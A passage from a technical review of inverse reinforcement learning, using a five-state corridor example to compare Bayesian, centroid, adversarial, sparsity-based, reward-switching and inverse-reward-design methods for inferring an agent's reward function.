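Suppose the corridor agent goes right in states 3 and 4 and stays in state 5. Let α = 1, and let the prior give equal probability to four reward functions from the first table: (a), +1 for state 5; (c), the state's number; (d), −1 for state 1; and (e), zero everywhere. Under (d) and (e), all available actions in these states are equally good, so the probability of the record is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.06. It is 0.30 under (a) and 0.44 under (c). The posterior probabilities are about 35 per cent for (a), 52 per cent for (c), and 6.5 per cent each for (d) and (e).

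So the zero reward function no longer does as well as the others, which is an improvement over assuming strict optimality. But (c) beats (a) only because some of the mistakes lose more reward under (c), and an agent that avoids a mistake is more likely to be one that would lose more by making it. If we multiply (a) by ten, the probability of the record under it rises to nearly 1, and it easily beats (c). When a record contains no mistakes, larger differences in reward always fit it better, so the prior has to limit their size.

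Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors, including a uniform one between fixed limits, others for problems in which most states have negligible rewards, and one for problems with a few valuable goal states. They also prove that if the agent is optimal and the observer knows its policy completely, the linear program of Ng and Russell, which penalises large rewards, returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior. In that case, the penalty is equivalent to a belief about what rewards are usually like, even though it looked like a convenience.

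An observer who needs a single reward function can take the one with the highest posterior probability, but the posterior often has several separate peaks. In one small example, the reward could plausibly lie in any of three states. One reason to prefer the posterior mean is that its optimal policy has the highest expected value. For a fixed policy, value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward function.

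Ziebart and colleagues objected to this model of choice. Suppose three routes with equal rewards lead from A to B. At the first fork, drivers choose between route 3 and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. A driver who weighs only the two options at each fork takes route 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In the maximum entropy model, each route has probability one third. On the taxi data, the fork-by-fork model matched 77.3 per cent of the distance, only 1.5 percentage points less than the maximum entropy model. A wrong model of how drivers choose would still distort the inferred reward, because the observer would explain the popularity of route 3 by something attractive along it.

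### The whole feasible set, or its average

An observer can draw some conclusions from the whole feasible set, which Metelli and colleagues proposed to estimate, without a rule for choosing among its members. For example, if the corridor agent's reward depends only on states, the four inequalities from the previous section imply that no state has a higher reward than state 5. The observer can assert this because it holds for every reward function in the set.

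Someone who has to act will still want one reward function, and the average of those that fit is an obvious candidate. An average requires a bounded part of the set, which Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior provides by limiting each reward to a range such as −1 to 1. Lazzati and Metelli proved that this prior can favour some policies over others, even though it weights all rewards in the range equally. An extreme case is the corridor with rewards on states, where staying put in every state is optimal only if all five rewards are equal. The uniform prior gives this probability zero, so it rules out a possible behaviour before anyone has observed the agent.

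Their own proposal is to limit the values of states and the gaps between actions instead of the rewards, with the limits set so that every policy is optimal for an equally large piece of the set. They call the average over the piece that fits the observed agent the reward centroid. It has a simple form, which follows from the formula r(s, a) = ν(s) − γE[ν(s')] − g(s, a). The limits on ν are symmetric around zero, so ν averages out to zero. The gap g is zero for the agent's own action, and it averages out to the same positive number for every other action. After rescaling, the centroid is

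- 1 for the action that the agent takes in a state it visits,
- 0 for any other action in such a state, and
- 1/A for every action in a state that the agent never visits, where A is the number of actions.

In the corridor, the centroid is reward function (f). For a soft-optimal agent that visits every state, it is log π(a | s). Both only restate the policy and don't identify a particular goal, because they average over all the goals that could explain the behaviour.

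Lazzati and Metelli simulated an agent that moves right for a few steps on a 10 by 10 grid and then stops. They then planned with its centroid in a second grid, where each directional action moves the agent the opposite way. The resulting policy favoured repeating the agent's original actions in the states it had visited. It resembled a policy designed purely to imitate the agent, except that it gave all visited states equal weight. They did not test whether the agent's own reward function would favour the same actions in the second grid, so the simulations do not show that the centroid generalises correctly.

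Lazzati and Metelli's prior changes with the environment, so it is hard to interpret as a belief about the agent, and they don't claim that it is one. They use it as a compromise between trusting an arbitrary reward function from the set that fits the behaviour and guarding against the worst one, an approach that can be overly conservative and hard to compute.

### Rewards that should transfer

An alternative is to restrict the reward function so that it carries over to new environments. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, does this by making the reward depend only on the state. Ramachandran and Amir had already used state-only rewards, but to avoid overfitting, since a typical record gives little information about the value of individual actions.

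Adversarial IRL trains a policy π against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from π. The discriminator calculates this probability as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f is the reward function under construction. The policy learns to maximise its total reward under f, while the discriminator adjusts f to distinguish the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. If the policy becomes a perfect copy of the demonstrator, the discriminator's best estimate is one half for every step, which means exp(f) = π(a | s). An unrestricted f therefore becomes log π(a | s), which is also the centroid for a soft-optimal agent. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Fu and colleagues considered this reward promising for imitation but found that it could cause errors in new environments.

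To fix this, they defined f as g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) and kept only g. The terms in h can absorb any potential shaping. If moves never fail, setting f equal to log π(a | s) gives g(s) = log π(a | s) + h(s) − γh(s'), which is the formula for the soft-optimal agent's feasible set with h in place of ν. Requiring g to depend only on the state then determines h up to a constant in the plain corridor, but not in the corridor with a clock. If the agent's reward also depends on its actions, for example because moving is tiring, no g that depends only on the state is correct.

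Even a learned reward function defined only on states can fit the demonstrations too closely. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained several maximum entropy methods on four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a plane from different sides. The learned rewards formed an X, high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. The same effect gave state 4 of the corridor its positive weight. New policies trained on these rewards from new starting positions ended at an average distance from the goal of 0.53 under adversarial IRL and 0.36 under an exact version of maximum entropy IRL. Both averages are rough because each comes from only three training runs.

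BC-IRL adjusts the reward function until a policy trained on it takes the same actions as the demonstrator. Since the policy explores widely during training, the reward function has to guide it from places that no demonstration covers. In a task with the goal at the centre, the learned reward rose steadily towards the goal from every direction, and new policies ended 0.04 from it. In the hardest test with a simulated robot arm, targets were spread over a much larger region than in the demonstrations, and the success rate was 76 per cent with BC-IRL, compared with 34 per cent with adversarial IRL.

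The X-shaped rewards failed largely because they guided learning poorly. With three times as much training, policies under the adversarial reward came within 0.08 of the goal, so that reward's peak was in nearly the right place. BC-IRL's success does not show that the demonstrator valued being close to the centre, because a demonstrator who cared only about reaching it could have supplied the same four paths.

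### Which uses survive a wrong choice

To compare the methods, suppose an observer has seen the corridor agent once in each state. The Bayesian row of the table assumes that α = 1, that rewards depend only on states, and that the prior is uniform between −1 and 1. The first change to the corridor swaps the controls, so "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. Pushing against an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The second change adds the lift from the previous section, which takes the agent straight from state 3 to state 5 when it chooses "stay". The agent starts in state 3 in both cases.

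| Method | Reward function returned | Prediction with swapped controls | Prediction with the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection method, first guess "stay in state 1" | −10, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29 for arriving in states 1 to 5 | goes to state 5 | takes the lift |
| Bayesian, most probable reward function | −1 for arriving in states 1 to 4, +1 for state 5 | goes to state 5 | takes the lift |
| Centroid for a strictly optimal agent | 1 for the agent's old action, 0 for any other | goes to state 1 | walks |

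Any of the three reward functions can be used to imitate the agent in the original corridor, since each makes the agent's old policy the only optimal one. In general, imitation requires a reward function that does not make worse behaviour optimal as well. This excludes the zero reward function, which makes every policy optimal. Lazzati and Metelli proved that the centroid meets this condition, provided that the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses.

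Observed behaviour supports a prediction in a new environment only where the feasible reward functions agree. All the feasible functions that reward only states agree that riding the lift is never worse than walking, because riding is worth 10r₅, walking is worth r₄ + 9r₅, and r₄ can't exceed r₅. They also agree about the swapped controls, because the agent can still make the same moves with different buttons. They disagree about whether the agent would walk on into a new sixth state, because the old behaviour puts no limit on that state's reward. The centroid's predictions differ because it allows rewards on actions. An observer who trusts the first two rows assumes that the agent cares only about where it is.

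A method that chooses the wrong reward function gives a wrong explanation of the agent's goal, and the usual tests may not reveal the error. Arora and Doshi recommend judging a learned reward function by how much value its optimal policy loses under the true one. Comparing the rewards directly would penalise harmless differences of scale, and counting the states where the policies differ would ignore the fact that one wrong action can ruin a task. But if the agent's real reward is 1 for arriving in state 5, all three reward functions in the table have zero error on this measure in the original corridor. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, ask for different evidence for different claims. Predicting unseen trips by the same population on the same network supports a claim about prediction in that setting. A claim to have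 recovered travellers' preferences needs evidence from an actual intervention, or from a simulation in which the researchers know the true preferences. The review found that evidence from interventions and from transfer between networks is still limited.

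## Sparse reward functions, and choosing the sparsest one that fits

People who describe a goal usually name one or two outcomes and leave out everything else. Similarly, when several reward functions fit the behaviour, many IRL methods prefer one that is zero almost everywhere. This narrows the choice a great deal, but the result depends on what the observer counts when measuring sparsity and how they describe the environment.

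### Five meanings of "sparse"

In the basic sense, a reward function is sparse if it is zero, or equal to a constant baseline, in all but a few states or transitions. Authors also use the word, or the same mathematics, for four other properties:

- **Reward only at the end.** Chess gives one reward per game, when the game is over. But the number of final positions with a non-zero reward is enormous, so this reward function is sparse in time without being sparse over states.
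- **A few large values.** Most rewards may be negligible without being exactly zero, as in some of Ramachandran and Amir's priors.
- **Few features.** Corridor reward function (c), the state's number, is non-zero in every state. It is also a single feature, position, with a weight of 1.
- **Few changes over time.** An agent's reward function may change while someone is watching it. If it changes only once or twice, the list of changes is sparse, even if every state has a different reward throughout.

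A method that searches for a reward function that is sparse in one of these senses may return one that is not sparse in the others, so "the reward is sparse" could be any of several assumptions.

### Sparsity depends on how one writes the reward function

In the corridor, reward function (a) has 2 non-zero entries out of 13. Potential shaping increased that to 8 without changing the behaviour. Subtracting 1 from every reward in (a) gives (b), which has 11 non-zero entries.

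The last difference is easy to remove by counting departures from the most common value instead of departures from zero. Then (a) and (b) are equally sparse. Shaping is harder to deal with, because it changes different entries by different amounts. One could decide to look for the sparsest of all the shaped versions, but even this doesn't give a unique answer. For (a), three versions tie with two non-zero entries each:

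- 1 for arriving in state 5 or staying there, which is (a) itself
- 10 for entering state 5, −10 for leaving it, and nothing for staying
- 1.11 for anything the agent does in state 5, including leaving

(The second uses a potential of 10 in state 5 and 0 elsewhere, and the third a potential of −1.11.) All three identify state 5, so sparsity locates the goal in this case. They differ in what the agent likes about that state, and no behaviour in the corridor could distinguish them.

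### Ng and Russell's linear program

The use of sparsity as a tie-breaker goes back to the first IRL algorithms. Ng and Russell suggested some "natural heuristics" for choosing among the reward functions that fit. If rewards depend only on states, their program chooses R to maximise

Σ over states of (value of the observed action − value of the next-best action) − λ‖R‖₁,

where ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, often called the L1 norm. R must make the observed policy optimal, and every reward must lie between −R_max and R_max. The sum of margins favours reward functions under which the agent had strong reasons for what it did. The penalty favours small rewards and, for a reason that the corridor makes clear, rewards of exactly zero. This λ is a weight that the designer sets, and it has nothing to do with the λ that measures how random a soft-optimal agent is.

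In the corridor, exactly two kinds of state reward with a single non-zero entry fit the policy, a positive reward for state 5, as in (a), and a negative one for state 1, as in (d), so counting non-zero entries can't decide between them. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the ambiguity of IRL with the same pair of explanations, since an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. If rewards can also depend on actions, nine kinds of reward function with one non-zero entry fit: a reward for staying in state 5, or a penalty for any one of the eight actions that the agent never takes.

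The margins do separate (a) from (d). Under (a), the agent's action beats the next-best one by 0.729 in state 1, 0.81 in state 2, 0.9 in state 3, and 1 in each of states 4 and 5, for a total of 4.44. Under (d), going right beats staying by 1 in state 1. In every other state, some other action is as good as the agent's, so the margin is zero and the total is 1. Both reward functions have the same penalty, λ, so the program ranks "likes 5" above "dislikes 1" at any λ for which it returns a non-zero answer.

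The corridor is small enough to solve the whole program by hand. For any reward function that fits, the sum of the margins is

4.439r₅ − 1.729r₄ − 0.81r₃ − 0.9r₂ − r₁.

A state's reward goes to the limit if the absolute value of its coefficient is larger than λ, and is zero if the absolute value is smaller. The answers below are for R_max = 1.

| λ | Rewards for arriving in states 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
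| below 0.81 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 0.81 to 0.9 | −1, −1, 0, −1, 1 |
| 0.9 to 1 | −1, 0, 0, −1, 1 |
| 1 to 1.73 | 0, 0, 0, −1, 1 |
| 1.73 to 4.44 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| above 4.44 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

So the designer can infer anywhere from zero to five non-zero rewards from the same behaviour. At λ = 1.5, the agent appears to want state 5 and dislike the adjacent state 4. This is an artefact of the objective, because a penalty on state 4 widens the margin both in state 4, where the alternative is to stay, and in state 5, where the alternative is to go back.

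In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) show that every such problem has a threshold value of λ, at and above which zero is an optimal answer. They recommend searching for a λ just below the threshold, which they say gives the simplest non-trivial reward function. In the corridor the threshold is 4.44 and the rule returns (a). They revived the program largely because it is convex, so a solver can reliably find a global optimum. Most IRL methods search for a local optimum and may return different answers on different runs, which is a serious problem for neuroscientists who plan further experiments around an inferred reward function.

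Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a 16 by 16 grid where 10 per cent of moves went in a random direction. They gave it a complete optimal policy and set λ to 2. The recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones (1 would mean they were proportional, and random rewards would score about 0). The best action under the recovered rewards matched the true policy in 94 per cent of states. The program admits only reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal, so the other 6 per cent are presumably ties between equally good actions, which were counted as errors.

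The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces an example from Ng and Russell in which the true reward function had a single rewarded state, and the estimate became simpler as the penalty weight λ rose. A penalty that pushes rewards towards zero ought to do well when nearly all the true rewards are zero, so tests like this can make the sparsity assumption look better than it is.

### Small rewards and few rewards

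The L1 norm, ‖R‖₁, is the sum of the sizes of the rewards. It is popular because a computer can minimise it far more easily than the number of non-zero rewards, though minimising one doesn't always minimise the other. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) proposed a method with no λ to tune. It is a version of the support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two classes of data, and it finds the reward function with the smallest ‖R‖₁ under which the observed action beats every alternative by at least 1 in every state.

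In the corridor, the method with the L1 norm returns a reward of 1.23 for state 5 and −0.1 for state 1. A single reward for state 5 would also meet the conditions, but it would have to be 1.37 to produce a margin of 1 as far away as state 1. Adding the small penalty on state 1 reduces the sum of the absolute rewards to 1.33. A reader who took this result literally would conclude that the agent slightly dislikes state 1, even though the conditions can be met without a penalty there.

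The method does come with a guarantee, and the argument for it is short. Suppose the observer knows the policy but has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. Each margin is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on those probabilities. Let ε be the largest error in any weight, and suppose that some reward function with ‖R‖₁ = 1 gives every margin a true value of at least β. Then:

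1. The errors can change a margin by at most ε‖R‖₁.
2. Scaling up the reward function that achieves β gives one that meets the method's conditions, so the method's own answer has ‖R‖₁ of at most 1/(β − ε).
3. Every true margin under that answer is therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is not negative as long as ε is no more than β/2.

With enough samples, the observed policy is optimal under the returned reward function in the true environment. Komanduru and Honorio show that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to n² log(nk)/β², for n states and k actions. If the best possible β is zero, no finite number of samples is enough, because even the smallest error can turn a tie into a loss. The best possible β is zero for the corridor agent that stays put in every state, because that policy is optimal only when the five rewards are equal.

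They tested the method on thirty randomly generated environments with 5 states and 5 actions, and thirty with 7 states and 7 actions. It succeeded in almost every trial once the number of samples passed the theoretical bound. Ng and Russell's program did far worse on the same estimates, and a likely reason is that it allows margins of zero. The discount factor was only 0.1, so rewards more than a step or two ahead hardly counted. The results may therefore not carry over to agents that plan further ahead.

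Success in these trials meant that the observed policy was optimal under the returned rewards. Komanduru and Honorio didn't test whether the rewards resembled any true ones. Their proof relies on the rewards having a small total, not on how many of them are zero. The guarantee would be just as good if the true reward function were dense, so it isn't evidence that sparse answers are more likely to be right.

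### A sparsity prior for imitation

Sparsity can be useful even to someone with no interest in the reward function. In behavioural cloning, a program learns to copy the demonstrator's recorded action in each recorded state. It has no guidance in other states, so small mistakes take it into unfamiliar situations where it makes larger ones. As Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, describe it, a method by Piot and colleagues from 2014 addresses this by adding a penalty on the rewards that the copied policy implies. If the program represents its policy by action values Q, and V is their smoothed maximum, the implied reward is

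R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')],

and the penalty is the sum of |R(s, a)| over all states and actions. This is the closed form for the soft-optimal agent again, with V in the place of ν. The demonstrator's choices leave V open, and the penalty selects a V that makes the implied rewards small in total. It also gives the program a reason to return to familiar ground. If the implied reward for an unrecorded step is close to zero, the value of that step has to come from where it leads, so steps that lead back towards recorded states get high values.

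To apply the idea to images and continuous positions, Reddy and colleagues estimated the penalty from samples and replaced the absolute value of each reward with its square, which has a smooth derivative. The square is a poor sparsity prior because shrinking a small reward to zero barely lowers the penalty. With squared rewards in Ng and Russell's program, all five states of the corridor would keep a non-zero reward however large λ became. Reddy and colleagues then showed that training with this penalty is nearly the same as a much simpler procedure, SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), which runs ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every step in the demonstrations and 0 for every step the learner takes itself. The two differ by a term for the value of the starting state.

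SQIL imitated well in two games where the learner started from positions that did not occur in the demonstrations. In a car-racing game, where it started at right angles to the track, it scored 375 on average, compared with 480 for the demonstrator and −45 for behavioural cloning. In a lunar landing game, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for behavioural cloning. When Reddy and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that the learner ignored where its actions led, its success rate in the landing game fell to 41 per cent. The direct version of the penalised method reached 66 per cent. These comparisons suggest that information about consequences matters a great deal, but none of them isolates the effect of sparsity.

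SQIL's reward is about as sparse as a reward can be in a game with millions of possible screens, and it contains no information about why the demonstrator acted as it did. It closely resembles reward function (f), which rewards the corridor agent for its own habits. It isn't strictly a function of states and actions, because the same step gets a reward of 1 in the demonstrator's record and 0 when the learner performs it. Reddy and colleagues don't claim to have found the demonstrator's reward function, and they list recovering it as future work.

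### Subgoals and rewards that change

An animal in an experiment may look for water, then food, then its nest. No single reward function on locations makes all of this optimal, since the animal leaves places it earlier worked to reach. Zhu and colleagues point out that Ng and Russell's program is then likely to return zero everywhere. They instead cut the record into segments and solve a small program for each, using only the states the animal visited in that segment. They treat any action that would lead outside those states as hitting a barrier and staying put.

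They tried this on a simulated snake that chased a reward around a 48 by 48 grid. Whenever the snake collected the reward, a new one appeared in a random cell. The record had 2,022 actions and 48 changes of location. The method took the cell with the highest reward in each segment between changes as the goal, and found every location correctly in under half a second in total. But the researchers had given the method the times when the reward moved, which are the hard part to find in a real experiment. Each segment also ended where the snake had just caught its target, so an observer who took the last cell of each segment would probably have done as well.

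Shehab and colleagues treat finding the cuts as the main problem. They model a soft-optimal agent that acts for a fixed number of steps T, with a reward function r_t that may be different at every step t. The feasible set has the familiar form, with λ = 1 and a separate ν for each step:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s')], with ν_T = 0.

If every r_t can differ, the ambiguity is even greater. For example, setting every ν to zero gives a reward function that changes whenever the policy does. Shehab and colleagues look for the member of this set with the fewest switches, meaning steps at which r_{t+1} differs from r_t. This is a sparsity problem because the goal is to have as many zeros as possible in the list of differences.

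Assuming that the reward stays constant for a while is informative because an agent with a deadline behaves differently as the deadline approaches. With one step left, its choices depend only on immediate rewards, so they show how the rewards for different actions compare in each state. With two steps left, its choices also show how much better one next state is than another. Few constant reward functions can account for both sets of choices.

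Problems that require counting zeros are usually hard to solve exactly, but this one has a fast exact solution. The algorithm works backwards from the end:

1. Find the longest final stretch of steps that a single constant reward function can explain. Testing a stretch means checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution, and repeated halving of the range finds the longest one quickly.
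2. Put a switch at the start of that stretch, and keep the values ν that the solution gives there.
3. Treat those values as the final values for the steps before the switch, and repeat until the beginning of the record.

Unlike in many greedy procedures, an early choice here can't spoil a later one, for two reasons. First, a reward function that explains a stretch also explains every shorter stretch within it, so reaching back as far as possible never makes the remaining part harder to explain. Second, whether a stretch has a constant explanation doesn't depend on the values at its end. Suppose a constant r explains the stretch with final values ν, but the later steps require final values V. Let δ = V − ν. Potential shaping then gives the reward r(s, a) + δ(s) − γE[δ(s')], which is still constant, explains the stretch and has the required final values. (The published proof by Shehab and colleagues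 changes the reward only at the last step of the stretch, which would itself create a switch. Applying the same shaping at every step fixes this.) Each switch that the algorithm places is therefore at least as early as the corresponding switch in any other explanation, and no other explanation has fewer switches.

They tested the algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid over 50 steps, with ten sets of rewards that each switched five times. Every state and action had a random reward, so the rewards were sparse only in that they changed rarely. The last column measures how well the intervals matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average score for random guessing.

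| Trajectories observed | Switches found, on average | Agreement with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| the exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

With limited data, the algorithm accepts any reward function that fits the estimated policy within its margin of error, and it never found more switches than there were. Shehab and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model stays simple while the evidence is weak. But it also means that the number of switches found depends partly on the amount of data. Given 200,000 runs of an agent with six successive reward functions, the algorithm would typically have found only two, and studies of animals will have far fewer runs to work with.

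The other method in the paper limits the number of features. It arranges the reward functions for all the steps as the columns of a matrix, whose rank is the smallest number of features that can produce every column through weighted sums. Minimising rank is hard, so the method instead minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This approximates rank much as the L1 norm approximates the number of nonzero entries. In the test, which used the same grid, the agent's rewards for a home cell and a water cell drifted over time, and the method recovered both features accurately.

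But a low rank doesn't determine the features. With suitable weights, "home" and "water" produce the same reward functions as "home plus water" and "home minus water". Shehab and colleagues therefore aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which isn't possible for an observer who doesn't know the true features.

The transfer test avoids this problem because it uses the reward functions, not the features. It takes the rewards learned on the open grid and computes the best policies for two altered grids, one with walls and one with cells that are hard to leave. It then measures how well these policies predict the behaviour of an agent with the true rewards. Scores closer to zero are better.

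| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Best policy for the low-rank rewards | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum entropy IRL with one constant reward function | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| An earlier method for drifting rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The low-rank rewards came close to the best possible score in both grids. Maximum entropy IRL did worse than the unchanged old policy in both, even though it had the true features. Assuming too few changes can therefore be worse than not inferring a reward at all. The comparison with the earlier method is less fair, because that method couldn't handle as much data and had far fewer demonstrations. The true rewards in this test also had exactly the structure that the low-rank method assumes.

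### When the sparsest reward function is wrong

Ng and Russell's program receives only the policy, so it returns the same answer for every agent that follows that policy. With λ between 1.73 and 4.44, it returns (a) for the corridor whether the agent's reward function is (a) or (c). If the agent has (c), this answer is wrong, but the error can't be detected until somebody adds a sixth state.

The program can also return the wrong reward function when the true one is sparse. Suppose the agent's reward function is (d), so it only wants to be out of state 1, and it walks to the far end because it happens to break ties that way. Although (d) is as sparse as (a), the program returns (a), because the sum of margins favours reward functions that give the agent a strong reason for everything it does. The observer can recover a sparse reward function only if that function explains the agent's whole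 policy.

The data can contradict the assumption of sparsity if the agent is soft-optimal and its rewards depend only on states. In the corridor, the agent's policy then determines the rewards up to an added constant. If the true reward function is (c), even the sparsest choice of constant makes only one of the five rewards zero, and the observer can see that the other four are not. Minimising the L1 norm gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The negative values don't show that the agent dislikes those states, since the constant is arbitrary. The sparsity assumption therefore affects the inferred reward most when the behaviour gives the least information about it.

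An observer who looks for a few rewarded states may also mistake a waypoint for a goal, for example when the recording stops too early. Suppose the corridor agent is on its way to state 5, but the recording covers only its moves from state 1 to state 3. The segment method can place rewards only in states within the segment, so it identifies state 3 as the goal.

A longer record doesn't help if the observer's model leaves out the reason for a detour. Suppose state 5 is behind a locked door and the key is in state 1. An agent that values only state 5 starts in state 3, goes left to fetch the key, then goes right to state 5 and stays. If the observer's states record the agent's position but not whether it has the key, the agent seems to want state 1 first and state 5 later, and a subgoal method would report a reward for each. Those two rewards predict that the agent would visit state 1 even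 with the door open, but it would actually go straight to state 5. If the states also record whether the agent has the key, a single reward explains the whole walk.

### Is the sparsest explanation the simplest?

Sparsity is usually defended as a form of simplicity. Komanduru and Honorio describe the L1 norm this way, and Shehab and colleagues cite Occam's razor for preferring few switches. The argument has some force, because a reward function with few non-zero entries has fewer numbers to adjust and so is less able to fit chance patterns in the recorded behaviour. It is also easier to check. "The agent wants to be in state 5" gives a definite prediction about any corridor with a state 5, while a table of 13 numbers may be hard to apply anywhere else.

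However, the count depends on how the observer describes the world. Suppose a more careful observer divides state 5 into ten positions, all of which the agent likes equally. "Likes the far end" now has ten non-zero entries, while "dislikes state 1" still has one. The sparsest explanation has changed, even though the agent and its behaviour have not. Similarly, reward function (c) needs five entries if the observer lists the states, but only one weight if position is a feature. The number of switches also depends on the description. Shehab and colleagues' motivating example is an agent that explores until it becomes thirsty, when its reward switches to reaching water. If the observer instead treats thirst as part of the state, the agent always wants water when it is thirsty, and its reward function never switches.

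Preferring the sparsest reward function is therefore only as justified as the choice of states and features, and the reasons for that choice have to come from outside the behaviour. For example, an experimenter who has put water in one corner of a cage, and knows that the cage contains nothing else of interest to a thirsty mouse, can reasonably assume one rewarded place and use IRL to study how the mouse gets there. An observer who assumes one rewarded place only because that makes the reward function sparser has no such support, and should check whether dividing the states differently changes the answer.

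## Reward functions specified only in part

In a sparse reward function, nearly every entry is zero. The designer chose some of those zeros deliberately but never thought about the others. A partially specified reward function makes this difference explicit by giving values for some states, features or outcomes and leaving the rest unspecified. An observer often has similarly partial knowledge of someone's reward function. For example, it may be obvious that a driver is heading home but not why she avoids the shortest road. In both cases, someone has to estimate the missing values.

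### A zero and a blank

Suppose a designer writes reward function (a), which gives 1 for arriving in state 5 and 0 for everything else, for a robot that starts in state 3 of the corridor. We add a side passage from state 3 to state 5 through two new cells, 6 and 7. Going straight takes two moves and is worth 9, while the side passage takes three moves and is worth 8.1. The designer has considered the side passage and doesn't mind whether the robot uses it, so the zeros for cells 6 and 7 are deliberate.

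Later, someone puts a vase in state 4, where the robot will knock it over if it goes straight. The reward function gives zero for this too, but because the designer didn't anticipate a vase. The robot receives the same number in both cases, so it takes the shorter route and breaks the vase. A penalty of more than 0.9 for breaking it would have made the robot take the side passage.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, compare this with the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence that a description of what an action changes must also specify everything that stays the same. Reward functions usually specify the task and omit the much longer list of things to avoid while doing it. There are at least three ways to read such an omission.

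| Reading | Reward for breaking the vase | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0 | the designer forgot something important |
| Ignorance | unknown, and possibly even positive | the robot needs a further rule for acting under uncertainty |
| "Leave it as it was" | negative, as for any other change | the designer would welcome some changes |

Ordinary reinforcement learning always uses the first reading.

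### The written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, adopt the second reading. They treat the written reward function as evidence about the one the designer intended, given the training environment the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to behaviour that scores well under the intended reward in that environment.

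Let v be the feature weights that the designer wrote and w the weights that the designer intended. Let φ(v) be the feature totals that a robot following v collects on average in the training environment. The probability of writing v is then

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ(v)),

where w · φ(v) is the intended value of the robot's behaviour and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

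P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w).

Here Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ(u)) over every reward function u the designer could have written. Without Z(w), the inference would favour weights that assign a high value to all behaviour.

Suppose the training environment didn't contain something, such as lava. No reward function makes the robot touch lava there, so the lava entry of φ(u) is zero for every u. The intended weight on lava therefore has no effect on the formula's numerator or on Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. The designer's zero for lava doesn't affect the posterior, because any other number would have led to the same behaviour in training.

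Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a sample of u values or apply maximum entropy IRL as if the designer had supplied β demonstrations with feature totals φ(v).

They tested the method on grids with a target, dirt and grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map added lava, which covered 5 per cent of it. A robot that used the posterior and planned cautiously entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward function literally, which gave it no reason to avoid lava. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but in the test one of them classified lava as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

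In the harder tests, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. The results were much the same as before when the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers, using samples of the three familiar terrains. Every method did worse when the designer instead used a classifier trained on those terrains, partly because it could classify lava as the target.

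The posterior alone doesn't make the robot cautious. Suppose the vase in the corridor is as unfamiliar as lava, and the robot draws three samples for the reward for breaking it: −2, 0 and 2. The mean is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward still goes straight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst sampled weight. Going straight is worth 9 − 2 = 7 under that weight, so the robot takes the side passage, which is worth 8.1. The robot would also avoid a pot of gold in state 4, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

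Planning for the worst case also depends on what counts as zero reward. Suppose we describe the same preferences as a reward of 2, 0 or −2 for leaving the vase intact. The worst case for the side passage is now 8.1 − 2 = 6.1, while going straight is worth 9, so the robot breaks the vase. The comparison therefore needs a reference point. In a preliminary test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the feature totals from training, which makes the robot prefer outcomes similar to those the designer saw.

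### What people have left undisturbed

The state of a room may be evidence about what people want, because the people who live or work there have usually arranged it to suit themselves before a robot enters. If a vase is still intact in a busy passage, they have probably been avoiding it. Shah and colleagues use this idea to infer preferences that nobody stated.

Suppose Alice has walked from state 3 to state 5. Each move or pause cost her 1, she had to arrive within three steps, and she chose between paths in the soft-optimal way, with λ = 1. If she didn't care about the vase, the probabilities are as follows:

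| Path | Probability | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| straight | 0.475 | broken |
| straight, after pausing in state 3 | 0.175 | broken |
| straight, pausing in state 4 | 0.175 | broken |
| side passage | 0.175 | intact |

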